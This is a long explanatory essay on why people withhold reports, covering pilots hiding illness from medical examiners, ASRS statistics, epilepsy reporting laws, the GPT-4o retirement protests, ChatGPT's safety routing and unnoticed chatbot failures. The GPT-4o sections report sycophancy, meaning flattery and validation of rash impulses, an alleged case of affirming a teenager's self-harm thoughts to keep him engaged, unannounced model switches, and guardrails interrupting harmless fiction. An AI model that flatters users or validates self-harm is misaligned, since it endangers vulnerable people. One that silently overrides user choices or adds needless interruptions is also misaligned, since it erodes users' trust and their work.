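NASA received 9,881 reports in April 2026, according to its *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,965 of them, and private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,579. The February total was 8,846. Both totals are below the 10,000 that NASA gives as its usual monthly minimum. The reporting system has now received more than 2.3 million reports.

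Some reporters don't seem to need the waiver. In one report from the June 2026 newsletter, the autopilot of an MD-11 airliner abruptly pitched the nose down just before touchdown, and the plane bounced. The first officer didn't believe the crew had exceeded any limits, but filed the report to "add to the value of the program". The captain had also entered the autopilot's failure in the aircraft's logbook.

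These numbers can't show what share of mistakes pilots report, because nobody knows how many they make. Reports can also outnumber events, since two crew members may describe the same landing, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems. NASA credits the steady supply of reports to its independence from employers and regulators. That is plausible, but a fair test would need a similar group of pilots who had to report to the FAA instead.

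### When illness grounds a pilot

Pilots have to meet medical standards to keep flying. A pilot who discloses a new symptom or condition at a routine medical examination may be grounded temporarily or permanently (Hoffman 2023, *Aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance due to fear for aeromedical certificate loss*). For some conditions that would otherwise disqualify a pilot, the FAA can grant a "special issuance", a medical certificate with extra requirements and reviews.

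The wait can be long, particularly for mental illness. Pilots may have to stop flying for three months if they change the dose of an antidepressant or anxiety drug, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026). Reuters also cites an expert panel convened by the FAA, which found that approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year. The panel also found that roughly one in five pilots and controllers who disclose a mental health problem have to stop working at first.

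So most people who report a mental health issue don't face immediate disqualification, although some may still wait months for a decision. Pilots may overestimate the danger of disclosure, as cancer patients may when they fear removal from a drug trial. But a one-in-five chance of losing their income is a good reason to hesitate, even for pilots who know the exact odds.

### How many pilots avoid care

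In a survey published in 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues asked American pilots whether fear of losing their medical certificate had led them to avoid health care. The survey ran online from November 2019 to August 2021. The researchers recruited pilots through social media advertisements and US Air Force medical clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*. Their analysis included 3,765 of the 4,320 people who agreed to take part.

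*Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that 2,111 pilots, or 56.1%, had a history of avoiding health care. This included seeking informal medical care (about 46%, according to Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment*), misrepresenting or withholding information on a health questionnaire (26.8%), and not disclosing a prescription medicine (7%).

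The 26.8% who left something off a questionnaire come closest to withholding a report, though some may have left off only something as minor as a sore knee. Hoffman, writing in Scientific American, gives seeking care outside the traditional system to avoid a record as an example of avoidance. A pilot who quietly asks a doctor friend about a sore knee has avoided the official system, but may have had nothing that the FAA needed to know.

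The survey can't show how common any of this is among all pilots, because the respondents chose to take part. A pilot with a grievance about medical certification is more likely to click on an advertisement about it, but one who is hiding a serious illness may be less likely to, even with a promise of anonymity, so the bias could run in either direction. Nobody checked the answers against medical records. The sample also included people who fly for fun, and ALPA warns that the results don't specifically reflect airline pilots.

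Health care avoidance was more common among pilots with more to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives rates of 72% for military pilots, 66% for civilians who fly for pay and 44% for civilians who don't. You'd expect this pattern if fear for a career drives avoidance. But these groups also face different medical standards, and the military figure comes from *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, a sub-analysis of only 264 pilots.

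Avoiding care can also harm the pilot. Hoffman tells neurologists they may need to evaluate and treat pilots more quickly than other patients, because pilots may arrive late. Doctors can give clot-dissolving treatment only for a limited time after symptoms start, so a pilot who waits to see whether the symptoms pass may arrive too late to receive it.

### Flight attendants and French pilots

A newer survey makes it harder to blame the FAA's medical certificate alone. *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (Miranda, Hoppes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,553 American flight attendants and compared them with Hoffman's 3,765 pilots. About 66% of the flight attendants reported at least one of four kinds of healthcare avoidance, compared with 56% of the pilots. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of avoidance were 1.56 times as high for flight attendants.

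Flight attendants have to show their airline that they are fit for duty, and they may lose money if they can't work. The result therefore fits the idea that people avoid doctors to protect their jobs, but it suggests that this can happen without a federal licence at stake. The flight attendants' rate is almost identical to the 66% for civilians who fly for pay, so much of the gap between flight attendants and pilots may come from the hobbyists in the pilot sample, who have no flying income to protect.

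In an anonymous online survey of 1,220 French airline pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate (*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 2025). The survey also found that 54% were willing to report their symptoms under a procedure that would guarantee no effect on their careers.

The 54% suggests that protection could bring in many reports, but it comes from a question about a hypothetical procedure that no regulator could easily offer. An examiner can't promise a pilot with psychosis that reporting it will have no consequences. The remaining 46% also shouldn't be read as the share who would stay silent even with full protection, since many of the 1,220 pilots presumably had no symptoms to report.

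### Mistakes and illnesses are different

NASA protects pilots who report mistakes, but the FAA doesn't protect those who report illnesses. This difference probably has a large effect on what pilots disclose, but comparing ASRS reports with health surveys can't show how large. ASRS figures are counts of the reports that arrive, while the surveys measure how many people admit to having hidden something. Pilots might hide as large a share of their mistakes as of their illnesses and still send ASRS thousands of reports a month.

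An altitude mistake is over once the pilot corrects it, but depression may still be present on later flights. A regulator who learns of the depression has to decide whether the pilot can keep flying, even after promising not to punish anyone.

The ASRS rules reflect this difference. They protect pilots from penalties for honest mistakes, but not in cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competency, where the pilot may be unfit to fly. This exclusion applies even if the pilot files on time and meant no harm.

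A breakdown also carries more stigma than a botched approach, which a pilot can tell colleagues about as a useful story. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (2025), a review, describes a culture in which pilots may see psychological difficulties as signs of personal inadequacy. Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas (2022), in *Breaking the pilot healthcare barrier*, likewise identify social norms and identity as barriers to care, along with concerns about the medical certificate.

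According to the 2025 review, pilots also tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. Some undisclosed illness is therefore unrecognized rather than concealed. A pilot who blames insomnia on a bad roster, for example, would tell the examiner the same thing even if continued pay were guaranteed.

### Drivers with epilepsy

Epilepsy offers a cleaner comparison because the law on the same illness differs between states. Six American states require doctors to report certain patients to the authorities. California, Delaware, Nevada and New Jersey require reports of conditions that involve lapses of consciousness, including epilepsy, according to *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians*. Oregon and Pennsylvania require reports of a much wider range of conditions, including poor eyesight and memory loss from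 Alzheimer's disease.

The penalties for doctors are often small, such as $50 per violation in New Jersey. The patient may lose a driving licence, and with it the only way to get to work. Patients in such states start to withhold information, according to the clinical review cited earlier.

That review gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The size is hard to measure because the seizures that matter are missing from the doctor's notes. Researchers could follow a state that changed its law and compare, before and after the change, how many patients treated for a seizure in an emergency department had told their usual neurologist about it. This would be better than asking patients what they would tell a doctor under each law, because people don't always do what they predict. The researchers would have to keep the answers from the licensing authority, or patients would have the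 same reason to lie to them as to their neurologists.

*Recent Medico-Legal Developments on the Issue of Epilepsy and Driver's License Requirements*, a review of Italian and European law, concludes that no data have proved that mandatory reporting reduces crashes. *Fitness to drive in seizure and epilepsy* says that mandatory reporting has no significant effect on accidents and that most of the world doesn't require it. If mandatory reporting did make the roads much safer, some concealment might be acceptable.

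Concealment could explain this. The law may take some dangerous drivers off the road while encouraging others to stop talking to their doctors, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. But seizures cause only a small share of crashes, so a law could prevent some of those crashes without visibly changing the total. It isn't possible to tell from the crash data which explanation is right.

### The case for grounding unfit pilots

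Passengers can't judge whether their pilot is well, and they can't leave mid-flight. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. His family doctor had concluded that he had "emergent psychosis", but he rejected the doctor's advice to get psychiatric care. Nobody told the Lufthansa medical team that oversaw Germanwings pilots, according to *Medical Privacy versus Public Safety in Aviation*.

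A duty on doctors to report might have kept him out of the cockpit, but only if he had still spoken openly to them, knowing they might report him. Patients in general value confidentiality highly. The same article cites a British Medical Association survey in which 93% of the public agreed that doctors shouldn't be expected to pass on information without the patient's consent.

Accident investigations provide evidence of concealed illness without relying on pilots' survey answers. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that 5% of fatal accidents in American general aviation in 2015 were related to health issues the pilot had not reported. The true share is probably higher, because toxicology tests after death can't reveal every way a medicine or an illness affected someone's flying.

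These accidents are a good reason to find unfit pilots and stop them from flying, but a weaker reason to make the rules harsher, because these pilots had already avoided detection under rules that could ground them. Harsher rules might catch more pilots like them or lead more pilots to hide illness.

To compare a strict rule with a flexible one, suppose that 100 pilots have the same illness (the numbers here are made up). Under the strict rule, 60 disclose it and the regulator grounds them all, while the other 40 fly untreated. Under the flexible rule, 80 disclose it. The regulator grounds 40 of them and lets the other 40 fly with treatment and monitoring, while the remaining 20 pilots still hide their illness.

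If each hidden pilot poses a risk h and each monitored pilot poses a risk m, the total risk is 40h under the strict rule and 20h + 40m under the flexible one. The flexible rule is safer if m is less than half of h. If only 70 pilots came forward under the flexible rule and half of them were still grounded, the total would be 30h + 35m, and treatment would have to reduce the risk by more than about 71% for that rule to be safer.

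The right rule depends on the illness. Many pilots with mild depression might fly safely with treatment, which is a reason for flexibility. Untreated psychosis is far too dangerous, so a regulator should ground a pilot who has it, even if the policy discourages some others from disclosing. Nobody has good estimates of how many pilots in either group would disclose under a different rule.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

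American regulators and lawmakers have been moving towards more flexibility, mostly for mental health. In August 2026 the FAA began allowing medical examiners to renew special issuance certificates for eligible pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions, according to Ryan's *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (2026).

On 24 September the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act. The bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical certification rules, and would authorise up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to recruit and train examiners, expand medical review and reduce the backlog. The FAA would have two years to adopt applicable recommendations from its 2024 expert committee or explain to Congress why it hadn't. According to Ryan's *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (2026), the House had passed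 its own version a year earlier but still had to act on the Senate's amended bill before it could become law.

In October the FAA released an online tool that lists acceptable medications and their waiting periods (Ryan, *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions*, 2026). Later that month, officials discussed plans to cut the backlog of medical reviews and simplify the requirements for some conditions (Ryan, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*, 2026).

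None of these measures guarantees that a pilot who discloses an illness will keep flying. They mainly shorten the wait or make it more predictable. The medication tool could help pilots who overestimate the restrictions, but for others it will confirm that starting a particular drug means months without flying.

Researchers could use the August change to test whether consequences affect disclosure. They could count how many pilots newly disclose depression or anxiety before and after the change, and compare the trend with conditions whose renewal rules stayed the same. Any increase may be small, because the change applies only to certificates after the first, and a pilot who newly discloses depression still has to get the first one.

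## GPT-4o: users who fought to keep a model with known faults

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update flattered users and encouraged them to act rashly. When the company removed GPT-4o itself that August, thousands of people protested online, and OpenAI restored it within days.

These users protested openly, so their campaign isn't evidence that anyone hid a fault. But in September OpenAI also began passing individual messages about sensitive subjects to other models. Users who wanted to stay with GPT-4o then had a reason not to mention distress, much as pilots have a reason not to mention depression to a medical examiner.

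### From the April update to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it stayed ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, which gave people time to build habits around it.

OpenAI released the faulty update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. It said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI accepted could raise concerns about mental health. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had said that a single default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

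On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI later said that some of these customers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued in California. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*, they claim that the chatbot validated their son's thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide. They allege that when he told it life felt meaningless, it sent affirming messages to keep him engaged.

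OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), whichever model the user had picked. Complaints about the switches grew later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the company was testing a "safety routing system" that might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. He said that each switch was temporary and applied to one message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced his statement.

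On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: the newer models now had more personality and more ways to adjust it, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said it knew the loss would frustrate some people.

The 0.1% figure understates the demand for GPT-4o. Most ChatGPT users were on free plans and couldn't choose the model, so the share among those who could must have been higher. Even 0.1% of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand.

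### Why people wanted it back

GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can switch it off for everyone at once. ChatGPT users could only complain or leave, whereas owners of old Medtronic pumps could ignore the safety notice and keep looping.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study by Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, covers the first days of the protest. Two researchers coded 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence. One creative professional called losing the model without notice a huge blow to business. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 6% expressed both dependence and attachment.

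Only 381 accounts wrote those posts, and people who were relieved or indifferent had little reason to use the hashtag. The percentages therefore describe what a committed group posted in nine days and can't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

Wu covered a longer period, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. An AI model sorted the posts using categories Wu had defined. It labeled 57,419 of them clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it.

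Among the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count in two categories. Only 11% cited personal support with tasks such as work and study, or a shared history of working with the model.

Wu's 28% and Lai's 13% have different denominators. Of all the posts Wu could classify, about 11% cited the lack of an alternative and about 15% cited trust and relationship. That 15% is well below the 27% Lai found for attachment, but the two studies defined their categories differently, and the early posts may have been more emotional.

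Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. As a check, one person and five AI models re-coded 200 of them. The person and the majority of the models agreed fairly closely on which posts cited the lack of an alternative, with a kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For trust and relationship, kappa was only 0.62. With agreement at these levels, reasons a few percentage points apart could easily change order.

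The fault and the appeal may have been partly the same thing, as they were with the insulin pumps. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable. A repair that made GPT-4o less agreeable might therefore have removed some of what people liked. However, the August protesters were defending the model after OpenAI had already undone its worst update, so they evidently still loved it with some of the flattery gone.

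### What the protesters asked for

About half of the posts that Wu could classify, 27,560 in all, made a specific demand. Many made more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
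| Provide fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve old versions or let people run them independently | 4% |
| Compensate users or offer other redress | 1% |

The sorting of demands has not yet been checked even to the limited extent that Wu checked the reasons, so small differences here mean little. The low figure for compensation is still striking. These users were asking for the service itself, which a refund would not have given them.

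OpenAI gave organisations longer access to old models than it gave individuals. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it (the dates are in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Enterprise and education customers can also turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

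People with some technical skill could try OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets other software use its models. In January the company said the API was not changing for now, but on 17 February it removed the version that had tracked the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent frozen version still available was from November 2024. Someone who had grown fond of the model in the summer of 2025 could therefore still use a version of GPT-4o, but it was slightly different from the one they knew.

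This is why some protesters wanted fixed copies of each version, or "open weights", meaning that OpenAI would publish the model's files for anyone to run. Open weights would guarantee that people with the equipment could keep using the model, but OpenAI would be unable to repair their copies, even if someone later found a new fault.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters described GPT-4o's successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint on GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each conversation had ten fixed user messages, and each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored every reply from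 1 to 10 on six measures.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising danger, but more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional.

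The two models' scores could differ much more in single conversations than on average. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that conversation. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

The test doesn't prove that the protesters imagined the change. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers scored empathy with their own software, and its measure may not match what users mean by warmth. The models also had instructions to be warm and supportive, and no memory of months of earlier chats. GPT-5-mini is a small model, not the GPT-5.2 that most people had moved to by the time GPT-4o was retired.

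The result on crises is easier to believe because clinicians working with OpenAI also preferred the newer model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that they judged an updated GPT-5 to give 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer where the user seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 39% fewer where the user showed signs of other serious mental illness. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and chose conversations that models often handle badly. The clinicians agreed with one another about a reply only 71–77% of the time.

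### The argument over routing

Routing was the mildest of OpenAI's remedies after August. People could keep GPT-4o for poems and business plans, while a model that handled crises better would answer worrying messages. Routing is close to a personal remedy, because each switch affects only the person who wrote the message.

The case for it starts with the number of people at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that would be about a million people a week. Someone in that state may not be thinking about which model is safest, and the model they chose weeks earlier for help with a short story is a poor guide to what they need now.

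Users objected mainly to the secrecy and the false alarms. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that the system often redirected harmless personal or emotional messages. Questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered a switch to another model. ChatGPT didn't mention the switches unless someone asked. A subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model to suit their tolerance for risk.

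Not all critics wanted the safeguards removed. *Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust*, a post on OpenAI's forum, accepted that filters were necessary for subjects such as violence, but objected that ChatGPT had started telling people to pause and reflect while they were writing fiction or holiday messages.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so about 11 in 12 switches would happen to people who weren't in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

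That can still be worthwhile, since a needless switch is a brief annoyance and a missed crisis might end in a death. But most of the people who are switched don't benefit, and they are the ones who post about the switches.

The same imaginary detector would miss 50 of the 500 real cases, and GPT-4o would answer those. The missed cases are probably the best safety argument for retiring the model altogether, although OpenAI cited usage and improvements to the newer models in its January announcement.

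Retiring a chatbot can also hurt people who depend on it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes a disabled woman who used ChatGPT to save her energy for the people she was able to see. Losing it would not give her a fuller social life, she said: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." She was talking about ChatGPT in general. Her worry is a good reason for a long, well-explained transition, but a weaker reason for keeping one model indefinitely if another can do the same for her and is safer in a crisis.

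### Do people hide distress to avoid a switch?

The decision rule also applies reasonably well to telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, although this, like a pilot's disclosure of depression, is not a report of a malfunction. An automatic system acts on the message, so p is fairly high, and L is losing a familiar voice at a bad moment. The user could avoid that loss by writing "rough week" instead of something more alarming.

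The most relevant survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026), covered 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that time, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

Participants ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three of the responses kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person. Each participant's score is the average rank of the responses that kept the conversation going minus the average rank of the other three. A first choice has rank 1, so a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a handoff. Scores can range from −3 to +3.

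Average support for a handoff was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. Support was therefore lowest among the people most likely to need a handoff, but their average was almost exactly neutral, so as a group they were divided or indifferent rather than opposed. Among all participants who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, 98% thought it should.

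When asked in the same survey why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 21.3% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's if the participant went into hospital. As with the concussed athletes, other motives were more common. 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry someone, and only about 6% gave fear or distrust of the care system as their most important reason.

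People who were afraid of professionals had told a chatbot instead, presumably because they expected fewer consequences. If they come to expect consequences for telling a chatbot too, some may stop. This worry is reasonable, but the survey can't test it, because participants ranked replies to an imaginary message and nobody observed what they typed when they were in trouble.

Tang and colleagues came closer to real experiences by interviewing 6 users and 10 mental health professionals about chatbots that refuse a request or redirect the conversation, which is similar to routing but not the same. One user felt ashamed after a refusal. Another stopped feeling safe because he was no longer sure how the chatbot would use what he had told it. A third switched to Google's Gemini, which is exit rather than concealment, though OpenAI would hear nothing from the user in either case. One man was angry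 at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help.

The disabled woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because a blunt refusal showed her that something she had said was "tripping the system". A clear notice of each switch would address the complaint about secrecy, but it would also help people learn which words to avoid.

The clearest account of someone withholding information comes from a therapist in the same study, who sometimes has to report that a client is suicidal. The therapist said clients often then think, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything," because they don't want another call to the police. This is one clinician describing how clients react to a person, and a visit from the police is far worse than a reply from a different model.

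OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If a user planned to hurt other people, human reviewers could ban the account and might contact the police about an imminent threat. A suicidal user who doesn't know about this distinction may expect a ban or a call to the police, which would be much worse than a change of model.

Privacy is another reason some people hold back from chatbots. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, quotes a user whose doubts about privacy made them cautious about sharing personal details, "especially my more sensitive thoughts". Those doubts are part of d in the decision rule, and they also apply to the data sent with feedback. Keeping the user on GPT-4o would not reduce them.

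None of these studies measured whether people reword or hide distress to avoid being routed to another model. Ni and Yang hypothesize that abrupt refusals may discourage people from seeking help, but they offer no new data. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers the moment after someone turns down a referral, when rewording might begin, but it codes the chatbots' replies, not what users go on to reveal.

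Chat logs could directly test whether users hid distress to keep GPT-4o, if enough people agreed to share them. Until late September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o could mention distress without being switched to another model. After that, mentioning it might trigger a switch. This mattered much less to people who were already using GPT-5. If explicit mentions of distress fell among GPT-4o users but not among GPT-5 users, and vaguer ones replaced them, concealment would be a likely explanation. Researchers would have to account for people who left ChatGPT, and people who hide their distress may also be reluctant to share their logs.

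Rewording one message may also work less well than it used to. OpenAI has since tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. The summaries could reduce false alarms by supplying context, but they could also make a disclosure affect later replies, which would give a cautious user more reason to say nothing.

Companies can't just stop responding to these messages. Tang and colleagues note that a 2025 California law requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Many people seem unlikely to follow the referral. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, over half had never tried a helpline.

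Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional help and the user contacting a professional. When the chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer, the odds that the user had contacted someone they trusted were about twice as high. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because people with supportive friends may get that suggestion more often. But a chatbot can make the suggestion without moving the user to another model. The same model can also give the reply that participants ranked highest, which acknowledges what the person said and then shows crisis resources.

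## What AI users leave unreported, and what reporting forms ask of them

Claude Opus 4.6 classified 63% of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem.

Some of these users may have noticed a fault and kept quiet, much as some GPT-4o users may have kept quiet about distress. But most of those who didn't report a fault probably never noticed it. Users who do report one often have to submit the whole conversation, which may reveal far more about them than about the fault.

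### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. They looked for such failures in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

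The researchers kept only English conversations. They left out those that ChatGPT had refused straight away, along with adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable ones, and picked 100,000 of the rest at random. AI models then assessed them in two steps:

1. Three models went through each conversation turn by turn, looking for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user.
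2. Claude Opus 4.6 read a short summary of those signals, without the conversation itself, and decided whether something had failed and whether the user had reacted.

Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations. It classed 49,368 of these as invisible and 7,632 as visible. In the other 5,557, the user caught some problems and missed others.

The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user stops typing with the problem unsolved. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the "confidence trap", a wrong answer that the chatbot states with certainty and the user accepts. In four rarer types, the chatbot drifts off the subject, repeats itself despite corrections, contradicts an earlier answer, or recovers only partly from an error. Opus assigned just 10 conversations to the eighth type, a catch-all.

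The 79% overstates how often people overlook errors. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object, which means almost any failure would count as invisible. Among longer conversations the figure was 50%. Even in those, a user who left without objecting may have noticed the error, or may have found the answer good enough.

The labels are also less certain than they look. Opus and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of their failure labels (a kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the summaries. When they read only the conversations, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. Kappa was only 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. The two models could also agree on a wrong label, and nobody asked the users whether they had got what they wanted.

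The researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to see whether they fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but that was nearly unavoidable because no user read the new answers. The replay is good evidence that the models had improved, but it can't show whether people now catch a larger or smaller share of the errors. People may check less carefully as errors become rarer.

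### Skilled users complain more

A follow-up study gives better evidence that many users don't notice failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used another AI model to rate how skilfully people worked with the chatbot in about 21,000 conversations, some as recent as July 2025. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% contained a failure, but only 22.1% of those were invisible.

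The skilled users ran into more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. They also complained much more, and 59% of their failures were fully visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates suggests that about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations contained a visible failure, compared with about 3% of the least skilled users'. A company that relied on complaints would hear from the most skilled users roughly 13 times as often per conversation.

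The comparison is partly circular because the model rated people as skilled if they questioned and refined the chatbot's answers, and questioning an answer also makes a failure visible. A separate test of each user's knowledge would avoid this problem. Still, the pattern is plausible and fits the earlier study, in which visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Code that won't run is easier to notice than a slightly wrong summary of a tenancy law.

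### What a chat log can't show

Suppose a rail company's chatbot wrongly tells four passengers they can have a refund, and all four close the window without replying. The first believes the answer. The second knows it is wrong and doesn't bother to tell anyone. The third looks for a way to report it and gives up. The fourth also knows it is wrong, claims the money, and hopes the company never fixes the chatbot.

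Only the fourth passenger has withheld a report, but the four transcripts could be identical. A log can show that someone didn't object, and sometimes that they noticed the problem, but not why they said nothing.

A study of invisible failures might not count the fourth conversation as a failure, since the passenger got what he wanted. The WildChat study also left out adversarial conversations, mostly attempts to get round ChatGPT's restrictions. People who make such attempts are the most likely to be pleased when they find a flaw. So the 79% isn't an upper limit on how much users hide, though concealment probably explains very little of it.

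### What a thumbs-down sends

A user who reports a bad answer has to accept the company's terms for feedback. Suppose a woman spends an evening asking a chatbot about her divorce. She uploads a bank statement, describes her husband's drinking, and then gets an answer about pensions that she knows is wrong. The quickest way to report it is the thumbs-down button below it.

If she is using ChatGPT, that one tap may let OpenAI train its models on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026). OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in training data before using it.

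Anthropic, which makes Claude, also stores the whole conversation. Its page *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations, and may train models on it. *How long do you store my data?* gives a retention period of five years.

She would have to sign in to rate an answer from Google's Gemini. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* warns that feedback includes the conversation it concerns and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Specially trained teams review it. For people who have turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats, feedback also includes the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (July 2026).

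| Company | What the company may use or keep after a rating | How long | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | No separate period given for feedback | Yes, even after opting out |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation, but not raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Google | The conversation and content in it; with Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years | Yes |

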